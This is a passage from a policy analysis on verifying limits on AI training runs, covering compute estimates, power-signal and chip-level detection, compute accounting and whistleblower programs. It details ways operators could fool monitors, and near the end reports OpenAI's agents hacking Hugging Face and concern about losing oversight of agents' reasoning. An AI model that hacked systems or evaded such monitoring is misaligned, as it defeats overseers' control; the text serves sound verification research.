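Epoch AI's figure for Chinese companies is much lower, at 1.16 million according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips also add up to 1.16 million, but this doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's figure, because ChinaTalk took both numbers from Epoch AI. The smuggling estimates are also related, since ChinaTalk used an earlier estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed that estimate's method of counting sellers.

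The estimate in ChinaTalk's second article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, closely matches the first article's, but mostly by luck. It looks like a better check because its author started from demand and didn't see the first result until he had finished. However, his total depends heavily on the share of chips he assumed were in use at any moment. He estimated that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a total of 2.8 million if 20% of the country's chips are in use. He considered anything from 10% to 30% reasonable, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

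### Chips in one country, users in another

Rented chips are a problem for any method that relies on finding the hardware, because a cloud customer uses them over the internet and can be on another continent. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) says that Nvidia chips can sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The article still described such access as a loophole on 10 November, despite the Commerce Department's added restrictions.

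*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives examples of how large these rentals are. The Shanghai company INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. At 40% utilization, Tencent's chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 11 weeks. A treaty that limited only training on Chinese territory wouldn't cover that run, and inspectors who searched all of China wouldn't find it.

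Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong for a run inside a single data center, where the customer only has to send instructions and collect the results.

American companies also rent chips. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but the ownership table lists nearly all of those chips under companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The estimate for OpenAI relies on power figures that OpenAI published, so it isn't an independent check on the company's claims about its size.

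The cloud company's records are better for identifying the user, since they show who signed the contract and who pays. They can still be misleading, because a customer can rent through a shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network, or split a run among several providers. They are also private. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves companies based in China, none would say. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would let the government require cloud companies to verify their customers. That would help establish who is renting the chips, though a verified customer could still misstate what it is running on them. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they technically could.

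## Telling what the chips are doing

A verifier who knows where the chips are and who rents them still has to find out whether they are training a model and, if so, when the run started and stopped. The chips in a large training run work in step, while chips that serve users mostly don't, and this difference can help the verifier tell the two uses apart.

### A pulse in the power supply

In an ordinary large run, each chip processes its share of the data, waits while all the chips combine their results, and then starts the next step. It draws a lot of power while computing and much less while waiting. Because the chips wait at the same time, their power swings add up. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the combined swings at up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations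 from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second.

Inference is less regular. Requests arrive at different times, and the software keeps adding them to a chip's batch and removing them, so its power draw fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

Engineers have recorded the training pattern in real hardware. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when the chips pause computation to communicate. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes a power trace recorded during large-model training, and notes that power also changes when all the chips wait for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state). *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides public readings, taken ten times per second,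 from H100s during training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. Recordings from entire large sites are mostly proprietary.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore tested detection on simulated data. In the simulated data center, one main job uses 90% of the AI power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is training in some five-minute recordings and inference in others. The pace of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the paper's program tracks the pulse as its frequency changes, using a technique from sonar. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those whose pace drifted moderately.

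With a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added up the evidence from successive recordings before raising an alarm, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, the program found only a third of the runs. An ordinary electricity bill is far too coarse, though it can show roughly when a large load began or ended. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) looks for synchronized jobs in the data that grid operators already collect. According to the paper, a job that runs on several campuses produces the same pulse at each. This could help detect training spread over many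 sites, but it would help less if the sites combine their results only occasionally.

These results are promising, but the detection rates aren't reliable estimates for a real site. The researchers based the training half of the simulation on published measurements, but constructed the inference half from descriptions of how serving software works. They also assumed that power drops by about 30% during communication. If the 80% drop in *EasyRider* is typical, the pulse might be easier to detect than they thought. But the program detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and some inference also has a rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight.

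A bigger problem is that owners already remove the pulse for innocent reasons, since the power swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. *EasyRider* describes a power supply that turns the sudden drops into gradual changes over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software removed the training pulses completely. A missing pulse is therefore only weak evidence that no training is happening. If a battery does the smoothing, a verifier with access can put a meter between the battery and the chips. The smoothing software fills the dips by drawing extra power, so even a meter close to the chips might not detect the pulse.

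Heat is even less informative about the type of work, because cooling systems respond much too slowly to show a pulse every second. A thermal camera can help show that a building has started operating, as at Vineland, but not what its chips are running.

Fast meters could still help check a claim like Anthropic's that it has delayed pretraining. In the simulations, the program found every run even when the main job used only 20% of the AI power, so it might detect pretraining at a site that also does other work. But it couldn't distinguish pretraining from another large synchronized training job, and the verifier would need a meter at every cluster the company uses.

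### Sensors on individual chips

A verifier with access to the servers can measure each chip separately. Three studies tested how well this works. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a current probe but made much longer recordings.

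| Study | Hardware | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of Nvidia chip, up to eight chips at a time | 1,404 runs, with nine counters read once a second | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 | 930 five-second recordings of current | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 | 23.4 hours of current | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training |

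Gargiulo and Kulp explain that the current reveals training because the chip updates the model's parameters after processing a batch of data. This step mostly moves data through memory, so the chip draws less current than during the calculations before it. Inference has no such step. Their classifier worked on models that were not in its training data, but all their training runs fine-tuned existing models of 4 to 21 billion parameters on a single chip, which is very different from pretraining a frontier model on 100,000 chips.

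The classifier in Rahman and Tajdari flagged 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work, so training is about 32 times as likely as other work to set off an alarm. At a site with 100,000 chips that only did inference, about 3,100 chips would set off false alarms at each check. If these errors were independent, they would be easy to distinguish from a site-wide training run, which would set off nearly 99,000 alarms. But the classifier would probably make the same mistake on chips doing the same work, so most of the site could set off false alarms at once.

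Classifiers can also do badly on hardware or workloads they weren't built for. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, a classifier built with data from one type of data center chip was more than 90% accurate on another type, but classifiers built for consumer chips were often less than 50% accurate on data center chips. Kimpson tested two published classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp on recordings from the same model of chip. One wrongly flagged all of the prompt processing, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one hidden training run.

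Built-in counters are easy to read, but the operator's software reports them and could send false values. With a current probe, the verifier only has to trust its own equipment, but somebody has to install and guard the probe.

Both classifiers were less accurate when the researchers disguised the training. Against the hardest disguises, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was between 43% and 87% accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected 48% to 88% of their hardest cases, and at least 98% after they added a test for the parameter update. Researchers don't yet know how well any of these methods would work against a state that had studied them.

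### Checking chips against a declaration

In Kimpson's method, the operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the current during that work, and a program later flags anything that differs from the recordings. The method therefore doesn't have to recognize training. In the experiment, the declared work was generating text, processing prompts and idling. The program detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

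An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing, for example, kept the alarm on almost continuously. The alarm is still useful for checking an operator's claim that its chips do only inference, as long as it leads to questions before any accusation.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The experiment also used a single model with 168 million parameters, whereas a large company serves many models and would have to record each kind of work. The recordings also have to cover several days, because in Kimpson's smaller test, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days when it relied on recordings from a single session.

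Badly chosen recordings can also make the monitor fail without anyone noticing. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the monitor what declared work looks like and a second set to set the alarm threshold, so that the monitor would flag about 5% of the declared work in the second set. When the first set contained only text generation but the second also included an idle chip, the idle chip scored as very unusual and raised the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts of training. It also raised no false alarms, so a verifier who judged it by false alarms alone would have thought it was working perfectly.

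A verifier could catch this mistake by sometimes running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. Kimpson's faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training. An operator could also spoil the recordings on purpose, so the verifier would have to supervise the recording process. Kimpson found that a simple test with known training doesn't expose every problem of this kind.

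### Network taps and logs on the chip

The verifier would use a network tap to compare the data passing between chips with what the declared job should have sent. Training and inference traffic should differ a lot, because chips training a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters, while a chip serving users sends out text.

Baker and colleagues think some network taps could be added to existing servers, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. They list the analysis as an unsolved problem, since the verifier would have to show that a cluster ran the claimed job and nothing else. There appears to be no published experiment that identifies large training runs from this kind of traffic, so there is less evidence for network taps than for current probes.

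Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting network traffic instead of interpreting it. For example, an operator could connect 128 chips to each other with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside. If that link carried 400 kilobytes per second, it could send roughly 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each second. A full update for a model with 405 billion parameters is about 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so sending it would take 23 days. The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves, but 128 H100s at 40% utilization would complete only 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days.

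This looks like one of the more practical ideas, because the verifier doesn't have to read any secret data. But better methods of compressing updates, or exchanging them less often, would make more training possible over the same link. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody had added another cable.

Logs on the chip could give the most detailed evidence. The chip, or a secure processor attached to it, would record traces of its work and perhaps snapshots of its memory, and the verifier would compare them with the declared code and model. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. But the verifier would have to trust the chip's design and the factory that made it, and the owner might have to replace insecure chips.

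In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one kind of attached processor could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, a period that has now passed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that monitoring from inside the chip relies on tamper-resistant ways of reading it and on firmware (the chip's built-in software) that can prove it is genuine, neither of which exists yet.

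### Re-running part of a declared run

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to use such logs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters in a form that inspectors could check later. The developer would keep enough information about the run, such as its code and data, to show how training had led to each snapshot. An inspector could then repeat a short part of the training from one snapshot and check whether it led to the next.

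The inspector needs to repeat only a small random sample of the run. Suppose a developer declares a 90-day run, divides it into 12,960 ten-minute segments, and falsifies a tenth of them. An inspector who repeats 44 random segments and always recognizes a false one has a 99% chance of catching at least one. If the developer falsifies only 1%, the inspector needs about 460 segments for the same chance.

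Checking even a small sample can take a long time. On a trusted cluster with a hundredth of the developer's chips, each ten-minute segment would take about 17 hours to check, and 44 segments would take a month. The 100,000-chip site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days, so the inspector would have to start checking during the declared run.

Later researchers have mostly tried to fit this idea into a larger system. Scher and Thiergart would have the verifier repeat the work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak it, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues made re-running part of their analog sensor layer.

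Chips can add numbers in a different order each time, so even an honest repetition of a computation may not match the original exactly. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check is an open problem. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated the check on a frontier-sized run.

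Re-running a declared training run also can't rule out other runs. A developer could declare one run honestly, pass every check, and train a second model on chips it didn't declare.

### The unexplained remainder

Compute accounting is supposed to close that gap by comparing the declared work with everything the chips could have done:

unexplained FLOP = chips × peak speed × time × achievable utilization − declared FLOP

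The 100,000-chip site can complete about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. Suppose the operator proves that it did exactly that much permitted work, so the remainder is zero. If the chips could have reached 44% utilization, a 10% error in the estimate, the verifier can't account for 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly a third of a banned 10²⁶ FLOP run.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the amount of unexplained computation grows in proportion to the time. After about 290 days, it would be enough for the whole banned run. At a site with a million chips, the same 10% error would be enough to hide three such runs every 90 days. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the error could hide 31 banned runs in 90 days even at the smaller site. To rule out even one, the verifier would have to know the utilization to within about 0.3%.

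Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best achievable utilization is another open problem. That utilization depends on the model, the network and the skill of the operator's engineers. An operator would also have an incentive to make its declared work look less efficient than it was, so that it seemed to take up more of the chips' time.

A power meter might seem to avoid the problem, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies a lot. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a range of about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and also on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator could declare work that might have been expensive, do it cheaply, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most that it could hide is:

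hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The table gives the results as a share of the chip's peak capacity, then applies the same shares to the 100,000-chip site. The last column is only illustrative, since nobody has repeated the measurements on H100s or across a whole site.

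| What the verifier knows | Most that could be hidden | At 100,000 H100s over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 9.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Also what the declared work costs in energy, from re-running it | 34% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 7.1% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also that the chip never sat cold | 5.9% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

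The top figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. Frontier training probably couldn't use that format. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, the figure would fall to 66%.

A real operator might not be able to reach these worst cases. In an experiment where an honest run and a cheating run used the same total energy, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. That is still far too much for a power meter alone to enforce a limit.

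Re-running lowers the bound only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound stays near 100% without it. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal, but they haven't tested this. Even under the most favorable assumptions in the table, the site could hide nearly half of a 10²⁶ run every 90 days.

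Total energy is a poor measure of hidden training, but the shape of the power signal seems fairly good at revealing that training is happening. A verifier would probably want both, along with a strict rule that operators declare all their work.

### When training consists mostly of inference

Most of these methods look for the regular parameter updates of conventional training. Reinforcement learning has these updates too, but much of the work happens between them. The model generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then updates the parameters to make good attempts more likely.

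As Rahman and Tajdari point out, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forward. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, a quarter of the arithmetic is inference. If it trains on only a tenth of the text, inference makes up 77%, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP contains only 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that looks like conventional training. Inference's share of chip time would probably be even higher, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

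If the same chips switch between generating text and updating the model, sensors may detect the updates, much as Kimpson's monitor detected short bursts of training among inference. But a developer can generate the text on separate chips, which would look much like chips serving customers. None of the three chip-level studies lists reinforcement learning among its training runs, so their accuracy figures don't show how well the methods would work on it.

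Network traffic might help show whether chips are generating text for reinforcement learning or serving customers, because chips used for reinforcement learning need frequent copies of the updated model and chips serving customers usually don't. This is only a plausible idea so far. A developer might reduce this traffic by sending only the parts of the model that had changed, and a company serving customers also updates its models from time to time.

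An agreement would also have to define what it limits. If the FLOP spent on generating text don't count, a developer could do most of a reinforcement learning run outside the limit. If they do count, the verifier has to separate them from inference for customers, which uses the same arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but accept that future agreements may have to cover inference and later stages of training.

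The same text could go to a customer today and into a training set next month, and a power meter would give the same reading for both. The engineers who handle the text would know where it went.

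## What insiders know and whether they come forward

Staff at an AI company often know things that instruments can't measure, such as what a model is for or why the company stopped a run. But each sees only part of the project, and most have good reasons to keep quiet. A verifier therefore needs to know which people could confirm a claim firsthand and how likely they are to speak.

### Access by role

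| Role | Can confirm at first hand | Usually hears from others |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the run | Purpose, results, size of the model and its dataset | Number of chips; what other teams are training |
| Cluster engineers | Number of chips in use, start and stop dates, interruptions | What the model is for |
| Data center technicians | Chip type, number of servers, installation dates | Whether the chips train models or serve customers |
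| Suppliers | Deliveries of chips, power equipment and cooling | Whether the equipment is in use |
| Finance and procurement staff | Spending and cloud contracts | What the chips did |
| Executives and officials | Who ordered the run, and why | Technical details |

Insiders in different roles can check each other's figures. A common approximation for the arithmetic in a training run is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

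A researcher knows the parameter and token counts needed to estimate training compute. For its largest Llama 3 model, Meta published 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also published the chip time, 30.8 million H100-hours, which a cluster engineer would know. At 40% utilization, that gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two estimates would agree at 34% utilization, which is plausible for a run with so many interruptions. To understate a run, a company would have to get both researchers and cluster engineers to lie consistently.

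One good witness can establish that a training run took place, but showing that none did requires knowing about far more of a company's computing. A member of Anthropic's pretraining team could confirm that the team hadn't started its next run, but couldn't rule out that another team was secretly training a model. An engineer who schedules jobs on all of the company's clusters could come close to ruling out a secret run. Few people have such a job, and even they might not know about a cluster that the company rented under another name.

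The number of possible witnesses also depends on how the violator cheats. According to Baker and colleagues, those who would know about a secret run on a known cluster include the researchers, the officials who ordered it, the cluster's managers and anyone who helps to fool the sensors. A hidden data center would also involve builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. Hiding a whole site is therefore riskier for the violator, although a builder may not realize there is anything to report.

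Tampering with chips would involve different people. An interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that a change to a chip's design needs several approvals, so many people at the manufacturer would normally know about it. An academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could perhaps identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report.

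### Ways for staff to talk

Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Staff may accidentally reveal a violation in interviews, for example when two engineers give different dates for the same training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A small country could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but it would have trouble checking what either one told it.

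Intelligence agencies may already have recruited people in the chip trade. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company with the missing chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset.

The hardest part of a whistleblower program is letting staff talk when their own government is watching them. Encrypted messages don't help an engineer if the government has compromised his computer or put a camera behind his desk. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a longer one wouldn't expose an informant. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so the program would have to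 choose whom to invite at the largest suppliers.

A state might send impostors, or leave out the people who know the most. The verifier could check the visitors against published research and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require. The visitors could also report the deception.

An employee could help expose a false declaration without knowing that a violation has taken place. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. A technician who had installed 20,000 chips would notice that a declaration of 12,000 was wrong, even if nobody had told him what the chips were for. The verifier would also take a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, to check that staff were reading the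 same declaration it had received.

This works well even when projects compartmentalize their staff, at least for claims about scale and timing. It is less useful for claims about purpose, because few people know the purpose and a state would choose them most carefully.

Both sides would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask. The employer could then ask its staff whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. But questioning staff after each visit would also give the employer a chance to find out who had talked.

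Acting on a report can expose its source. If inspectors go straight to a server hall that only six people know about, the employer can narrow the source to those six. The verifier could hide that visit among routine ones, but this would use up inspections and delay the response.

### The case for starting with people

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work. They point out that both have strong precedents and can help verify many kinds of claims, from how a developer trains its models to how many chips a factory makes. Governments that reached an agreement next year could start interviewing people long before they had trustworthy chips.

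Baker and colleagues agree that these methods are unusually feasible on short notice, but say it is unclear how well they would work, because a violator could use a small, loyal team. They suggest offering informants rewards and asylum, but doubt that these would overcome a determined effort to keep staff loyal and compartmentalized.

Staff have the most to fear in authoritarian states. Chinese law allows life imprisonment for passing state secrets to foreigners, and a death sentence in the gravest cases. Asylum may not help an engineer whose parents can't leave the country. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that nuclear disarmament treaties require every state to make reporting violations a legal right and duty of its citizens, an idea he called societal verification. An AI agreement would need at least to exempt people who report violations from secrecy laws, though a state that planned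 to cheat could pass such an exemption and ignore it.

Whistleblower programs could therefore favor the less open side. Suppose insiders would report 30% of American violations but only 5% of Chinese ones, and each government thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is cheating. If nobody comes forward, China's estimate of the chance that the United States is cheating falls to 7.2%, while the American estimate for China falls only to 9.5%. The United States would have good reason to ask for additional verification, such as access to Chinese data centers.

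If automation leaves few human witnesses, AI systems might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them. A violator could remove this behavior, but whoever removed it would be another possible witness.

### Do large secrets leak?

People who trust these methods often assume that a secret shared by hundreds of people can't last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put this claim into mathematical form. Let p be the chance that any one participant exposes the secret in a year, N the number of participants and t the number of years:

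chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one participant exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes's main value for p is about 4 in a million. He wanted to show that supposed hoaxes such as a faked Moon landing could not have lasted. For a hoax with 411,000 participants, the formula gives a 95% chance of exposure in under four years. But for a secret training project with 1,000 participants, it gives only a 0.8% chance of exposure in two years.

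Taken at face value, this is a strong argument against relying on leaks. But the value of p comes from only three secrets, all of which came out. For each one, Grimes's method finds the p that would give even odds of exposure by the time it happened:

| Secret | Participants | Years | p per person per year | Chance of exposure for 1,000 people over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | 0.8% |
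| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | 0.8% |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 35% |

Grimes used the lowest value because it was the most favorable to the conspirators. That makes sense for debunking hoaxes, but a verifier estimating how often violators get caught has no reason to prefer 0.8% to 35%.

The sample leaves out every secret that was never exposed, which biases all three values upward. The participant counts probably bias them downward. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are roughly the whole staff of the National Security Agency, and most of them presumably knew nothing about it. If only 1,000 knew, the same method would give a secret project of 1,000 people a 21% chance of exposure in two years. We can't determine from the model which of these errors is larger.

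A secret can also leak to a rival without becoming public, and that kind of leak would be enough for a government checking a treaty. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center. The public learned very little about it until the 1970s, but one of the staff, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

With any of these values, insiders would be unlikely to expose a short run in time to stop it. Even with the FBI value, 1,000 people would have less than a 2% chance of exposing a 29-day run before it finished. But the preparations would take longer than the run, which would give people more time to talk.

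### Who reports fraud, and what rewards do

Corporate fraud provides better data because there are many more cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job.

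These figures again cover only detected frauds. If those are about a third of all corporate frauds, as the estimate that Epoch AI borrowed for its smuggling model suggests, employees exposed roughly 6% of all frauds. A secret training run might have more witnesses than a typical accounting fraud, but staff would also be less sure that it was illegal. If employees exposed secret training runs at a similar rate, their silence would be very weak evidence that no such run had taken place.

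The reports can also come late. In a 2024 survey, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners examined 1,921 fraud cases. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and employees gave about half of those tips. A typical fraud had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

Money seems to encourage insiders to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, Americans can sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of what the government recovers. The law often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care companies differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

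*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) makes a better comparison, using appeals court decisions that had made these rewards more or less attractive in different parts of the United States. Where the incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly worthless.

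Rewards can still attract many bad tips. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Its program received about 3,000 tips in 2012, its first full year, and nearly 25,000 in 2024, more than 14,000 of which came from two people. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently. This would discourage people from inventing claims, but an honest engineer would get nothing if the company deleted the logs before the verifier could check them.

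The rewards would have to be large. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in company shares if he speaks, and thinks the verifier has a one in four chance of confirming his report. He needs a reward of $8 million to break even, not counting any harm to his salary or future career. The SEC can pay rewards that large out of fines. A treaty organization would probably need its members to provide the money in advance.

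### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create one. California and the European Union have rules in force.

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
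| EU AI Act, with the EU's general whistleblower directive | Reporting channel open since November 2025; protection since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and former staff | Inside the company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Employees and contractors, current and former | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

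California's AI law protects reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of the act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened some of the safeguards that critics had wanted. As a result, the law probably doesn't cover a cluster engineer who knows the size and dates of a run, because managing safety incidents isn't his job. California's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported a suspected breach of the law, but a company can exaggerate or understate a training run without breaking the law.

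The EU rules fit claims about scale better. A developer that wants to sell in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. An engineer who knew that his company had hidden such a run could therefore report a breach, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. It is less clear how much an EU directive could help an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fired him for reporting it.

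The US bill would protect reports about breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could allow the theft of advanced AI, and failures to respond to "a substantial and specific danger". Whistleblowers who won a case would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants the bill also to forbid employers from discouraging reports and to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

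Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The article also says the bill offers no financial rewards. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Securities law may be the most useful US law for checking a claim like Anthropic's delay, though it isn't specific to AI. Anthropic is now a listed company, so a false statement about the delay could be securities fraud if it misled investors about something important. An employee who told the SEC could qualify for a reward, and SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop such reports. Such a report wouldn't help a foreign government much, since the SEC has no duty to pass on what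 it learns.

### What happened to people who spoke

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) also describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases, and that other employees notice this.

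OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

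Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and that he believed OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

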